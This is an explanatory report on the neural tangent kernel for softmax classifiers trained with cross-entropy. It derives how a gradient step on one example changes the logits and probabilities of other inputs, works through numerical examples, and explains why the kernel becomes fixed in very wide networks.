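# The neural tangent kernel and softmax classifiers: how training changes predictions

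## Background: softmax, cross-entropy, gradient descent and kernels

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a neural network's outputs change during training by gradient descent. A training step on one example alters the network's weights, and because every input passes through the same weights, the outputs for other inputs change too. The kernel measures the strength of this effect for each pair of inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that, as a network grows very wide, the kernel stops depending on the random starting weights and stops changing during training. Training the network then amounts to fitting a function with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, which is an older and better understood procedure. Most of the theory that followed concerned regression, where a network predicts a number, and it needs some changes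 to cover classifiers, which predict probabilities through a function called softmax.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier with K classes takes an input x, such as an image, and outputs K raw scores, one per class. These scores are the *logits*, z(x) = (z₁, …, z_K). They can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. Softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

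The exponential makes every entry positive and the division makes the entries sum to one. Training compares p with a target y, which is also a probability distribution over the classes. Usually the target is *one-hot*, with all its probability on the correct class. *Label smoothing* instead leaves a little probability on every class. The cross-entropy loss for one example is

ℓ = −(y₁ log p₁ + … + y_K log p_K)

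with natural logarithms. For a one-hot target only one term survives, minus the log of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class.

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the categories cat, chicken and dog. If the logits for an image are z = (2, 1, 0), their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so p = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and the classifier favours cat. If the image shows a chicken, the target is y = (0, 1, 0) and the loss is −log 0.245, about 1.41, compared with 0.41 if it shows a cat.

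To see how the loss depends on the logits, put the softmax formula into it. Because the entries of y sum to one, the loss becomes

ℓ = −(y₁z₁ + … + y_K z_K) + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The derivative of the first part with respect to z_j is −y_j. The derivative of the second part is exp(z_j) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is p_j again. So the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is simply

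∂ℓ/∂z = p − y

In the chicken example, the gradient with respect to the logits is (0.665, −0.755, 0.090). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the *prediction error* r = y − p, here (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090), drives learning. The chicken logit should go up and the other two should go down, cat much more than dog because the classifier gave cat far more probability. If we could adjust the logits directly, adding 0.1 × r would give (1.933, 1.076, −0.009) and reduce the loss from 1.408 to 1.307. But training can only change the weights, which all inputs share, so a step on one example can also change the predictions for others.

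The entries of r sum to zero because y and p each sum to one. The length of r is at most √2, however wrong the classifier is. With squared error, by contrast, the gradient is z − y, which grows in proportion to the distance from the target.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If the logits (2, 1, 0) become (7, 6, 5), each exponential is multiplied by e⁵, which cancels in the division. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so K − 1 numbers are enough to determine them for K classes. This complicates the theory slightly, because one direction in the space of logits has no effect on the loss. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, handle this in two ways. One is to subtract the average logit from each logit, so that the centred logits sum to zero. The other is to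 hold the logit of a reference class at zero. With two classes, the second method leaves a single logit z, and the probability of the non-reference class is the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Much of the mathematical work on classifiers treats only this two-class case.

One more formula will be useful. A small change δ in the logits changes the probabilities by approximately

(diag(p) − ppᵀ) δ

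where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This matrix is the *softmax Jacobian*. For the example, it is

| | cat logit | chicken logit | dog logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat probability | 0.223 | −0.163 | −0.060 |
| chicken probability | −0.163 | 0.185 | −0.022 |
| dog probability | −0.060 | −0.022 | 0.082 |

Raising the chicken logit by 0.1 therefore adds about 0.018 to the probability of chicken, most of which comes from cat. Each row of the matrix sums to zero because softmax is shift invariant. The matrix is also the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. Its entries shrink toward zero as p approaches certainty on one class, so a confident classifier's logits can change a lot while its probabilities barely change.

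### Gradient descent and gradient flow

Let θ stand for all the weights of the network in one long vector, and let L(θ) be the sum of the cross-entropy losses over N training examples. Gradient descent repeats the update

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where ∇L is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. The *learning rate* η sets the size of the step.

Discrete steps are awkward to analyse, and the theory mostly replaces them with a smooth curve. *Gradient flow* is the differential equation

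dθ/dt = −η ∇L(θ)

in which one unit of time t corresponds to one step of gradient descent. Take a single weight with loss ½sθ², where s is the curvature. A gradient step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηs, whereas gradient flow over one unit of time multiplies it by exp(−ηs). With ηs = 0.1, ten steps leave 0.349 of the starting value and the flow leaves 0.368. Shrink the learning rate tenfold and take a hundred steps, and descent leaves 0.366, nearly the same as the flow. With ηs = 2.5, on the other hand, each step multiplies the weight by −1.5 and descent blows up, while the flow settles calmly at zero. The approximation is good when steps are small compared with the curvature, and it can be worthless when they are not.

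For least squares, *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) bounds the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow. The bound is proportional to the step size and grows exponentially with the training time multiplied by the largest curvature. Deep networks have no formula this simple, but *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) derives the leading part of the error, which increases with the learning rate and with the steepness of the loss along the training path. In its experiments, a large part of the error arose early in training.

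In practice, gradient descent can stay close to gradient flow at much larger step sizes than the bounds cover. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared training runs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, that differed only in step size. Going below a conventional step size changed the path only slightly, even though that step size was many orders of magnitude larger than the paper's theorem allows. These were simple networks on an easy task, so the result gives some support for using gradient flow but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate for large models. Gradient flow also uses the whole training set at every instant, whereas practical training usually uses a small random batch for each step.

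### Kernels

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that returns a number for how similar two inputs are. *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) motivates kernels with the problem of generalizing from labelled examples to a new input, which should get the label that goes with similar examples. This requires choosing a measure of similarity between inputs, and the kernel is that measure. Labels are easier to compare because they either match or do not.

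Not just any similarity score will do. A kernel has to equal an inner product of features,

k(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩

for some map Φ that turns each input into a vector, possibly a very long one. The benefit is that a method can be linear in the features, and so easy to analyse, while remaining nonlinear in the inputs. Hofmann and colleagues' introductory example is a two-class rule that averages the feature vectors of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average. Written out, the rule needs only the average similarity of the new input to the examples of one class, minus its average similarity to those of the other, plus a constant. The features themselves drop out. A prediction that is a weighted sum of similarities to training examples is the form that keeps returning in the theory of the tangent kernel.

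The *kernel matrix* lists the similarities between all pairs of training inputs. Call it G, with entries G_ij = k(x_i, x_j). A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart. For three inputs on a line at 0, 1 and 3, with σ = 1, the matrix is

| | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.135 |
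| 3 | 0.011 | 0.135 | 1 |

Because a kernel is an inner product, its matrix has a special property. For any numbers c₁, …, c_N, the sum of c_i c_j G_ij over all pairs is the squared length of the vector c₁Φ(x₁) + … + c_NΦ(x_N), and a squared length cannot be negative. A symmetric matrix with this property is *positive semidefinite*. If the sum is strictly positive except when every c is zero, the matrix is *positive definite*, which is the same as all of its eigenvalues being positive. A kernel is positive definite if its matrix is so for every finite set of distinct inputs. (Terminology varies. Hofmann and colleagues use "positive definite" for the weaker property and add "strictly" for the stronger one. From here on "positive definite" means the stronger one.)

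Some similarity scores are not kernels. Suppose A and B have similarity 0.9, B and C have similarity 0.9, A and C have similarity 0, and each has similarity 1 with itself. With c = (1, −1, 1), the sum Σ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is 3 − 3.6 = −0.6. No feature vectors could produce these scores, because two vectors that both lie close to a third cannot be at right angles to each other.

The smallest eigenvalue matters most for training. In the Gaussian example it is about 0.38. Moving the second input from 1 to 0.1, close to the first, lowers it to about 0.005. The kernel then barely distinguishes the two inputs, so a method that relies on it will be very slow to give them different outputs. If the smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero, the method cannot correct some pattern of errors on the training set. Positive definiteness rules this out, which is why proofs that training reaches the lowest possible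 loss so often depend on it.

For a classifier with K outputs, the kernel's value at a pair of inputs x and x′ is a K-by-K matrix, whose entry in row j and column l links output j at x to output l at x′. The kernel matrix on N training examples then has NK rows and NK columns, and the definitions of positive definiteness apply to it unchanged.

### Where the tangent kernel came from

In 2018, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proposed taking features from the network itself. They used the gradient of the output with respect to the weights as an input's feature vector, so two inputs count as similar when the same weight changes move both outputs. They then described training in *function space*, by following the outputs instead of the weights. This helps because a loss such as squared error or cross-entropy is convex in the outputs, so any local minimum is a global one, but it is generally not convex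 in the weights. Their framework allowed for general losses, but they worked out only squared error in full, and most later theory also used it. With squared error and a fixed kernel, the outputs obey a linear differential equation with an exact solution. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, wrote that solution down for any moment of training, but had no equivalent for cross-entropy. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, point out that many researchers kept using squared error even for classification. Cross-entropy needs its own treatment for two reasons. First, softmax makes the equation for the outputs nonlinear, so the exact solution no longer applies. Second, with one-hot targets the loss has no minimum at any finite logits. It keeps falling as the correct logit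 pulls away from the others, so training has no natural stopping point and the weights may move far from where they started.

Softmax can be either the network's last layer or part of the loss. If it is the last layer, the outputs are probabilities, and their tangent kernel changes during training even in very wide networks. Plenk and colleagues avoid this by treating softmax as part of the loss, so the network's outputs are the logits and the kernel is the kernel of the logits. The rest of this report does the same.

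### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K, N | number of classes; number of training examples |
| m | width, the number of units in each hidden layer |
| θ | all the weights of the network |
| z(x) | logits for input x |
| p(x) | probabilities, the softmax of the logits |
| y | target distribution |
| r = y − p | prediction error |
| η, t | learning rate; training time, with one unit per gradient step |
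| Θ̂(x, x′) | empirical tangent kernel: the K-by-K matrix of inner products between the weight gradients of the logits at x and at x′, for the network at a given moment |
| Θ(x, x′) | neural tangent kernel: the fixed, non-random kernel that Θ̂ approaches as m grows |

The symbols Θ̂, Θ and η follow Lee and colleagues. Other letters differ from paper to paper, sometimes in confusing ways. Lee and colleagues write n for the width and k for the number of classes. Plenk and colleagues also write n for the width, but their bold **p** is the target distribution, which is y here.

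## How one training step changes the predictions on other inputs

When a classifier takes a gradient step on a picture of a chicken, its logits for a second picture change too. The change depends on how far the step moves each weight and how strongly each weight affects the second picture's logits. The chain rule gives both quantities, and the tangent kernel appears when they are multiplied and summed over the weights.

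### The equation for the logits

Write J(x) for the matrix of derivatives of the logits at x with respect to the weights. It has K rows, one for each class, and one column for each weight. Since the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is −r, the chain rule gives −J(xᵢ)ᵀrᵢ as the gradient of the loss on training example i with respect to the weights, where rᵢ is the prediction error on that example. Gradient flow moves the weights against the sum of these gradients:

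dθ/dt = η Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀ rᵢ

Now take any input x, whether or not it belongs to the training set. As the weights move, its logits change at the rate J(x) dθ/dt, so

dz(x)/dt = η Σᵢ J(x) J(xᵢ)ᵀ rᵢ = η Σᵢ Θ̂(x, xᵢ) rᵢ

The K-by-K matrix J(x)J(xᵢ)ᵀ is the empirical tangent kernel. Its entry in row j and column l is the inner product of the gradients, with respect to the weights, of logit j at x and logit l at xᵢ.

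*Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) derives the same equation with an extra factor for the softmax temperature, and describes it as "exact in the limit of small learning rate". The derivation does not depend on the network's width, and under gradient flow the equation holds for a network of any size, because Θ̂ is always computed from the current weights.

The equation does not determine the logits by itself, because the kernel depends on the weights. Consider a network with two weights, a and b, and a single output f = ab. The derivatives of f are b and a, so the kernel is a² + b². With weights (1, 1), the output is 1 and the kernel is 2. With weights (2, 0.5), the output is also 1, but the kernel is 4.25, so the same prediction error would move the output more than twice as fast. Two networks can therefore have the same outputs and still learn at different speeds.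 *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) makes the general point that the equation for the outputs is incomplete, unlike the equation for the weights, because the outputs do not determine the kernel. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) remarks that the derivation takes only three lines, yet the kernel "looks hopeless to work with". The kernel is a sum over all the weights, changes as they change, and depends on their random starting values.

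Even so, the equation has a useful consequence for the loss. For an input x with target y, the loss changes at the rate −r(x)ᵀ dz(x)/dt, which is

dℓ(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ r(x)ᵀ Θ̂(x, xᵢ) rᵢ

Summing this change in loss over the training set gives −η times a quadratic form in the kernel matrix. Because that matrix is positive semidefinite, the quadratic form is never negative, so the training loss can never rise under gradient flow. The loss on an input outside the training set can rise or fall, depending on how the error on that input aligns with the logit changes that the training examples cause there. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) extends this analysis to any quantity computed from the outputs, such as the test loss or the product of two logits, and finds that the kernel mainly determines the change in each case.

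### Steps of finite size

Practical training takes steps. After one gradient step on example i, the logits at x change by

z_new(x) − z(x) = η Θ̂(x, xᵢ) rᵢ + an error of order η²

If the step uses a batch of examples, their first-order contributions to the change in another input's logits add. This estimate has some error because it uses the slope of the logits at the start of the step, and the slope changes as the parameters move.

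The first-order estimate of the new output can have the wrong sign when the step is large. *Unified Dynamics of Training, Learning, and Inference in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which the two-weight network starts at a = b = 1 with loss f²/2, so the target is 0 and the prediction error is −1. The kernel is 2, so for a step with η = 0.6 the estimate is 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2. The weights actually move to (0.4, 0.4), and the output is 0.16. The gap is 0.36, which in this example is exactly η². With η = 0.06, the estimate is 0.88, the true output is 0.8836 and the gap is 0.0036. A step ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller, but covering the same training time then takes ten times as many steps, so the accumulated error falls only about tenfold.

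*Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (Ren, Guo and Sutherland, 2022) bounds the error of the first-order approximation for a step on a single example. The bound grows with η² and with the squared size of J(xᵢ). It doesn't depend on the size of the prediction error r, which is at most √2. Yi Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), assumes that the network is differentiable near its current weights and that its gradients stay bounded. Practitioners clip large gradients partly for this reason. Ren argues that the first-order term dominates over one step or a few, but accepts that higher-order terms can matter over a long run. The η² error also has a constant factor that depends on how sharply the network's outputs at x curve as the weights change, so two networks with identical kernels can have very different errors at the same learning rate.

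There is an exact formula for a finite step as well. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, follow the straight line from the old weights to the new ones and average J(x) along it. They keep J(xᵢ) fixed at the old weights, because those are the weights at which training computed the gradient. The change in the logits is then exactly

z_new(x) − z(x) = η × [average of J(x) along the step] × J(xᵢ)ᵀ rᵢ

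In the two-weight example, the derivatives (b, a) fall from (1, 1) to (0.4, 0.4) and average (0.7, 0.7). The average's inner product with the starting derivatives (1, 1) is 1.4, whereas the kernel was 2. Using 1.4 gives the correct output, 1 − 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.16.

Bell and colleagues reproduced the outputs of small trained classifiers to machine precision by adding such terms over every step. They also found that training with the step sizes people use in practice does not follow gradient flow closely, so kernels built only from start-of-step gradients accumulate significant error. This seems to conflict with the MNIST comparison described earlier, in which cutting the step size below a conventional value hardly changed the path. The two studies used different networks and measured different things, and neither shows how good the approximation is for a large model. The exact formula averages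 one Jacobian but not the other, so swapping x and xᵢ changes the result, whereas a proper kernel must be symmetric. Bell and colleagues restore the symmetry by treating training inputs and test inputs as separate kinds of object.

All of this assumes plain gradient descent. An optimizer such as Adam scales each weight's step separately and carries over part of earlier steps. The scaling multiplies each weight's term in the inner product by its own factor, so the kernel for the step is a reweighted version of Θ̂.

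### Which classes move, and how far

In the term Θ̂(x, xᵢ) rᵢ, the prediction error rᵢ determines which classes the training example pushes and how strongly. If the network assigns probability 1/3 to each of three classes and the label is class 1, the error is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Once the network assigns 0.99 to class 1 and splits the rest evenly, the error is (0.01, −0.005, −0.005). The example then barely pushes the outputs for any input, even when its kernel values are large.

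The kernel block Θ̂(x, xᵢ) fixes how much of that push arrives at x. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, use this as their definition of similarity: two inputs are similar if changing the output for one inevitably changes the output for the other. For a network with one output, the smallest change of weights that raises the output at x by ε raises the output at x′ by

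ε Θ̂(x′, x) / Θ̂(x, x)

to first order. The measure is not symmetric. Suppose Θ̂(x, x) = 2, Θ̂(x′, x′) = 0.5 and Θ̂(x, x′) = 0.5. Raising the output at x by 0.1 raises the output at x′ by 0.025, but raising the output at x′ by 0.1 raises the output at x by the full 0.1. With several outputs the fraction becomes a matrix product, Θ̂(x′, x) Θ̂(x, x)⁻¹, which multiplies the desired change in the logits at x.

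Charpiat and colleagues arrived at this definition while trying to explain a surprising result. They had trained a network to align maps of buildings with satellite images, using badly aligned maps as training data. After three rounds of training and realigning, the median error had dropped from 18 pixels to 3.5, so the network was far more accurate than its training labels. If many training inputs have similar kernel values with x, their errors enter the sum over i in the kernel equation with similar weight, and the random part of the labels largely cancels. This may explain the network's accuracy.

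For a classifier the block also has off-diagonal entries, through which an error on one class moves the logit of another. The smallest network that shows this has one input number x, one hidden unit with value ux, and three logits z_j = w_j u x. The derivative of z_j with respect to its own output weight w_j is ux, and with respect to the other two output weights it is zero. Its derivative with respect to the hidden weight u is w_j x. So

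Θ̂_jl(x, x′) = x x′ (u² + w_j w_l) if j = l, and x x′ w_j w_l otherwise

With x = x′ = u = 1 and output weights (1, 1, −1), the block is

| | error on class 1 | error on class 2 | error on class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| logit 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| logit 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| logit 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

An upward push on class 1 alone also raises logit 2 and lowers logit 3, because all three logits depend on the shared weight u. Increasing u raises the hidden unit's value, which raises every logit with a positive output weight and lowers every logit with a negative one. Changes to the output weights cannot cause this, since each affects only one logit.

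Lee and colleagues show that the tangent kernel of a larger network is also a sum of contributions from its layers. If the last layer is linear, its weights contribute the inner product of the two inputs' final hidden activations times the identity matrix. This contribution has no off-diagonal part, so any spillover between classes comes from the earlier layers. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) splits a language model's kernel this way into a "Representation" part and a "Gradient" part. In very wide networks with random output weights, the off-diagonal products mostly cancel, and the kernel becomes class-diagonal.

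Most practical networks, however, have kernels "very far from being diagonal", according to Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022) in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*. They compared the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of the blocks for 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They studied the question because researchers often assume that every block is a single number times the identity, which saves a factor of K² in memory. The full kernel for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes more than 1.8 terabytes in double precision.

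To get that number, Mohamadi and colleagues take the gradient of the sum of all the logits, divided by √K. They prove that at initialization the relative error of this shortcut shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the width. The sum is a slightly odd choice for a softmax classifier, because it tracks equal shifts in every logit, the one kind of change that doesn't affect the probabilities. It works at initialization because the output weights are random, which makes all directions statistically alike. The proof does not extend to trained networks, though in their experiments the shortcut's predictions became closer to the full kernel's during training.

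The entries of r sum to zero, so adding the same number to every entry in a row of the block changes nothing. Adding the same number to every entry in a column changes all the logits at x equally, which does not affect the softmax output. Only the centred block therefore matters for the predictions. Multiplying Θ̂ on both sides by I − 11ᵀ/K, where 1 is the vector of ones, gives this centred block. Plenk and colleagues use the same matrix to centre the logits. A block can have large off-diagonal entries without causing confusion between classes, provided that the entries are all equal.

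### From logits to probabilities

The softmax Jacobian turns a small change dz in the logits at x into a change dp in the probabilities. Written out for a single class, it gives

dp_j = p_j (dz_j − Σ_l p_l dz_l)

The sum is the average change in the logits, weighted by the current probabilities. A class gains probability when the change in its logit is greater than this average, which can happen even if the logit falls.

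So a class can gain probability even when its logit falls. In the chicken example, adding 0.1 times the error to the logits lowers the dog logit by 0.009 and the cat logit by 0.067. Because cat holds most of the probability, the probability-weighted average logit falls by 0.027. The dog logit falls by less than this average, so the dog probability rises slightly, from 0.0900 to 0.0915.

Combining the softmax Jacobian with the kernel gives the change in the probabilities at x after one step on example i:

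Δp(x) ≈ η (diag(p(x)) − p(x)p(x)ᵀ) Θ̂(x, xᵢ) rᵢ

Ren, Guo and Sutherland proved this three-factor decomposition, which holds up to the order-η² error discussed above. The prediction error is evaluated on the training example, the softmax Jacobian on the observed input, and the kernel block on both.

Dividing each dp_j by p_j gives a version for log-probabilities, which Ren's thesis uses throughout:

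Δ log p(x) ≈ η (I − 1p(x)ᵀ) Θ̂(x, xᵢ) rᵢ

Multiplying a vector by I − 1pᵀ subtracts the probability-weighted average of its entries from each entry. Ren calls the three factors 𝒜, 𝒦 and 𝒢, and defines 𝒢 as p − y, which is why the formula in the thesis starts with a minus sign. The log form suits cross-entropy because, with a one-hot label, the loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class. Other researchers have since applied the formula to the fine-tuning of language models and, in *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), to image classifiers trained on partly labelled data.

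When the network is confident, a change in the logits has little effect on the probabilities but can still have a sizeable effect on the log-probabilities. The eigenvalues of the softmax Jacobian are all non-negative, so the largest is at most their sum, 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²). This sum is 2/3 for three equally likely classes and about 0.02 when one class has probability 0.99. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026), a paper on training language models, uses this to show that the Jacobian multiplies the size of any change in the logits by at most 2(1 − p_max), where p_max is the largest probability. If the top logit exceeds every other by at least g, then 1 − p_max is at most (K − 1)exp(−g), so the response of the probabilities shrinks exponentially as g grows. The matrix I − 1pᵀ, which gives the change in log-probabilities, does not shrink this way, so a change in the logits can multiply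 an unlikely class's probability by a sizeable factor while barely changing its value.

With cross-entropy loss, a training example that the network gets confidently wrong still has a strong effect on the logits. Suppose the network has logits (0, 6, 0) for a training input whose label is class 1. The probabilities are about (0.0025, 0.995, 0.0025), and the loss is 6.0. The error, the one-hot label minus the probabilities, is close to (1, −1, 0), almost as large as it can be. If the input's kernel block with itself is 0.5 times the identity and η = 0.3, one step raises the probability of class 1 only to 0.0033, but the loss falls to 5.7. Training with squared error on the probabilities would change the logits much less, because the error would also be multiplied by the training example's softmax Jacobian, which is tiny here.

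The division between kernel and error is partly a matter of convention. Bell and colleagues count the log-softmax as part of the network, so its outputs are log-probabilities. Cross-entropy is linear in log-probabilities, so its gradient with respect to them depends only on the target and stays constant during training. In the notation used here, r = (I − p1ᵀ)y, so the factor I − p1ᵀ moves into the kernel and the constant target y replaces the error. This lets Bell and colleagues collect the contributions from all training steps into a single weighted sum of kernel values. However, the kernel then depends on the network's current predictions and shrinks as the network fits its training data, the drawback already noted for networks that end in softmax.

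### A worked step

Suppose a network with three classes trains on one input, which has label class 1 and logits that are all zero. The probabilities for this input are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and its error is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). A test input has logits (0, 1, 0) and probabilities (0.212, 0.576, 0.212), so the network predicts class 2 for it. The kernel block between the two inputs is 0.5 times the identity, and the learning rate is η = 0.3.

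The change in the test logits is 0.3 × 0.5 × r = (0.1, −0.05, −0.05), and the new logits are (0.1, 0.95, −0.05). Their exponentials are 1.105, 2.586 and 0.951, which sum to 4.642. Dividing each by this sum gives the new probabilities, (0.238, 0.557, 0.205).

For the first-order estimate, the probability-weighted average of the logit changes is

0.212 × 0.1 − 0.576 × 0.05 − 0.212 × 0.05 = −0.018

Subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the old probabilities, from each logit change gives the estimated changes in the log-probabilities, (0.118, −0.032, −0.032). Multiplying these by the old probabilities gives changes of (0.025, −0.018, −0.007), so the estimated new probabilities are (0.237, 0.558, 0.205). The estimate is off by about 0.001. All of this error comes from the curvature of softmax, because the example treats the logit changes as exact. Applying softmax to the new logits,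 as above, avoids this error but would not remove the error from the network's own curvature.

If the test input belongs to class 2, this step raised its loss slightly, from 0.551 to 0.585, because training on an example of class 1 made class 1 more likely on the test input and class 2 less likely. Ren's thesis shows the same effect on MNIST, where a deliberately large step on a handwritten 4 raised the probability of "4" for an image of a 9 and had almost no effect on an image of a 0.

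Now suppose classes 1 and 2 interact, with 0.4 in the two off-diagonal entries that link them. The error's downward push of 1/3 on class 2 contributes −0.167 to logit 2 through the diagonal entry, but its upward push of 2/3 on class 1 contributes +0.267 through the off-diagonal entry. Multiplying the sum by η gives a rise of 0.03 in logit 2 on the test input, even though the step treated class 2 as wrong. The probability of class 2 rises from 0.576 to 0.582, so the test loss now falls if class 2 is the correct answer there.

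If instead all six off-diagonal entries are 0.4, the spillover doesn't change how the classes rank. The block is then 0.1 times the identity plus a matrix with 0.4 in every entry. Because the errors sum to zero, the second matrix contributes nothing, and the result is the same as for a class-diagonal kernel of strength 0.1.

| Kernel block | Change in test logits | New probabilities | First-order estimate |
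|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on the diagonal | (0.10, −0.05, −0.05) | (0.238, 0.557, 0.205) | (0.237, 0.558, 0.205) |
| also 0.4 between classes 1 and 2 | (0.06, 0.03, −0.05) | (0.221, 0.582, 0.198) | (0.221, 0.582, 0.197) |
| also 0.4 between every pair of classes | (0.02, −0.01, −0.01) | (0.217, 0.572, 0.211) | (0.217, 0.572, 0.211) |

Finally, consider the class-diagonal block again, now with a confident test input whose logits are (0, 6, 0). The logits again change by (0.1, −0.05, −0.05). The probability of class 1 rises from 0.0025 to 0.0029, a gain of 0.0004, compared with 0.026 for the less confident input. Its log-probability rises by 0.150, compared with 0.116 for the less confident input.

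## Why the kernel becomes fixed when the network is very wide

The empirical kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes as the weights move. Both effects shrink as the network gets wider. At initialization, each kernel entry is an average over many random hidden units, so it gets closer to a fixed value as the number of units grows. During training, the distance the weights move does not grow with the width, and over that distance the output of a wider network is closer to a linear function of the weights. The kernel therefore stays close to its starting value.

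The kernel can approach a non-random limit without staying constant during training, and vice versa. Jacot and colleagues begin with a model whose output is a weighted sum of P random functions, where only the weights train. The model is linear in its weights, so its kernel stays exactly constant during training. If P is 10, the kernel depends heavily on which ten functions were drawn, but as P grows, it approaches a non-random limit. A neural network is not linear in its weights, so both properties need an argument.

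### How the weights are scaled

Consider a fully connected network, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The input x has d entries and each hidden layer has m units. The layers compute

h₁(x) = √(c/d) W₁ x

h_next(x) = √(c/m) W σ(h(x))

Here h is the vector of values in one layer, h_next is the vector in the following layer, and σ is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. The last such vector is the logits, and no activation function follows it. Every entry of every weight matrix W starts as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The constant c sets the overall scale. (Bias terms would only add a constant to the covariances below.)

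The *NTK parameterization* divides each sum over a layer's m units by √m. A sum of m terms of size 1 with random signs has a typical size of √m, so this division keeps the values in every layer *of order 1*, meaning that they neither grow nor shrink as m increases.

Most practical code uses the *standard parameterization*, which drops the factor √(c/m) and instead draws the weights with variance c/m. The two versions compute the same random functions at the start, but the derivative with respect to a weight is √(m/c) times as large in the standard version, so the kernel is m/c times as large. Lee and colleagues show that the two versions train identically if the standard network's learning rate is proportional to 1/m and the NTK network's learning rates are adjusted layer by layer to match. Jacot and colleagues used a learning rate of 1.0 in their experiments, which they compare to a rate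 of 0.01 in a conventional network of width 100.

### The kernel at initialization

Start with the values in the hidden layers. Each entry of h₁(x) is a sum of normal random numbers, so it is normal too. For two inputs x and x′, the covariance of the entry's two values is

S₁(x, x′) = c xᵀx′/d

An entry of the next layer is a sum of m independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is also close to normal when m is large. Its covariance is

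S_next(x, x′) = c E[σ(u) σ(v)]

where E is the average over a pair of normal variables (u, v) with mean 0, variances S(x, x) and S(x′, x′), and covariance S(x, x′). Different units in a layer become independent of each other in the limit. The starting logits are therefore K independent random functions, and they remain random however wide the network is. Two very wide networks with different random weights have nearly the same kernel but start with different predictions.

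The kernel follows a similar recursion. For the first layer, the derivative of a unit with respect to its own weights is √(c/d) x, so its kernel Θ₁ is just S₁. Now suppose that Θ is the kernel for the units of one hidden layer, and consider unit j in the next layer:

z_j = √(c/m) Σᵢ w_ji σ(hᵢ)

Two groups of weights affect z_j. The first group is its own incoming weights, w_ji. The derivative with respect to w_ji is √(c/m) σ(hᵢ), so these weights contribute

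(c/m) Σᵢ σ(hᵢ(x)) σ(hᵢ(x′))

to the kernel. This is an average over m units, and it converges to S_next(x, x′). The other group is all the weights in earlier layers, which act on z_j through the hidden units hᵢ. By the chain rule they contribute

(c/m) Σᵢ w_ji² σ′(hᵢ(x)) σ′(hᵢ(x′)) Θ(x, x′)

The sum has only one index because the previous layer's kernel has no entries that link different units, a fact that the next subsection explains. The average of w_ji² is 1, so the contribution converges to D(x, x′) Θ(x, x′), where

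D(x, x′) = c E[σ′(u) σ′(v)]

Adding the two contributions gives the recursion

Θ_next(x, x′) = D(x, x′) Θ(x, x′) + S_next(x, x′)

Jacot and colleagues proved that the empirical kernel converges to this limit as the layer widths go to infinity. Greg Yang later extended the result to many other architectures.

For the activation function ReLU, σ(u) = max(u, 0), the averages have simple formulas. Take c = 2 and scale the inputs so that S₁(x, x) = S₁(x′, x′) = 1. If S(x, x′) = cos α in one layer, then

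S_next(x, x′) = (sin α + (π − α) cos α)/π

D(x, x′) = (π − α)/π

For two inputs at an angle of 60 degrees, the recursion gives:

| Network | S(x, x′) | D(x, x′) | Θ(x, x) | Θ(x, x′) | Θ(x, x′)/Θ(x, x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no hidden layer | 0.500 | – | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| one hidden layer | 0.609 | 0.667 | 2 | 0.942 | 0.471 |
| two hidden layers | 0.684 | 0.708 | 3 | 1.351 | 0.450 |

Each weight matrix adds 1 to Θ(x, x), so in a network with two hidden layers, the last layer contributes only a third of it. The earlier layers also learn, even though each of their units changes very little. The final column is the spillover ratio from the previous section. In the network with one hidden layer, the smallest weight change that raises an output at x by 0.1 also raises the same output at x′ by 0.047.

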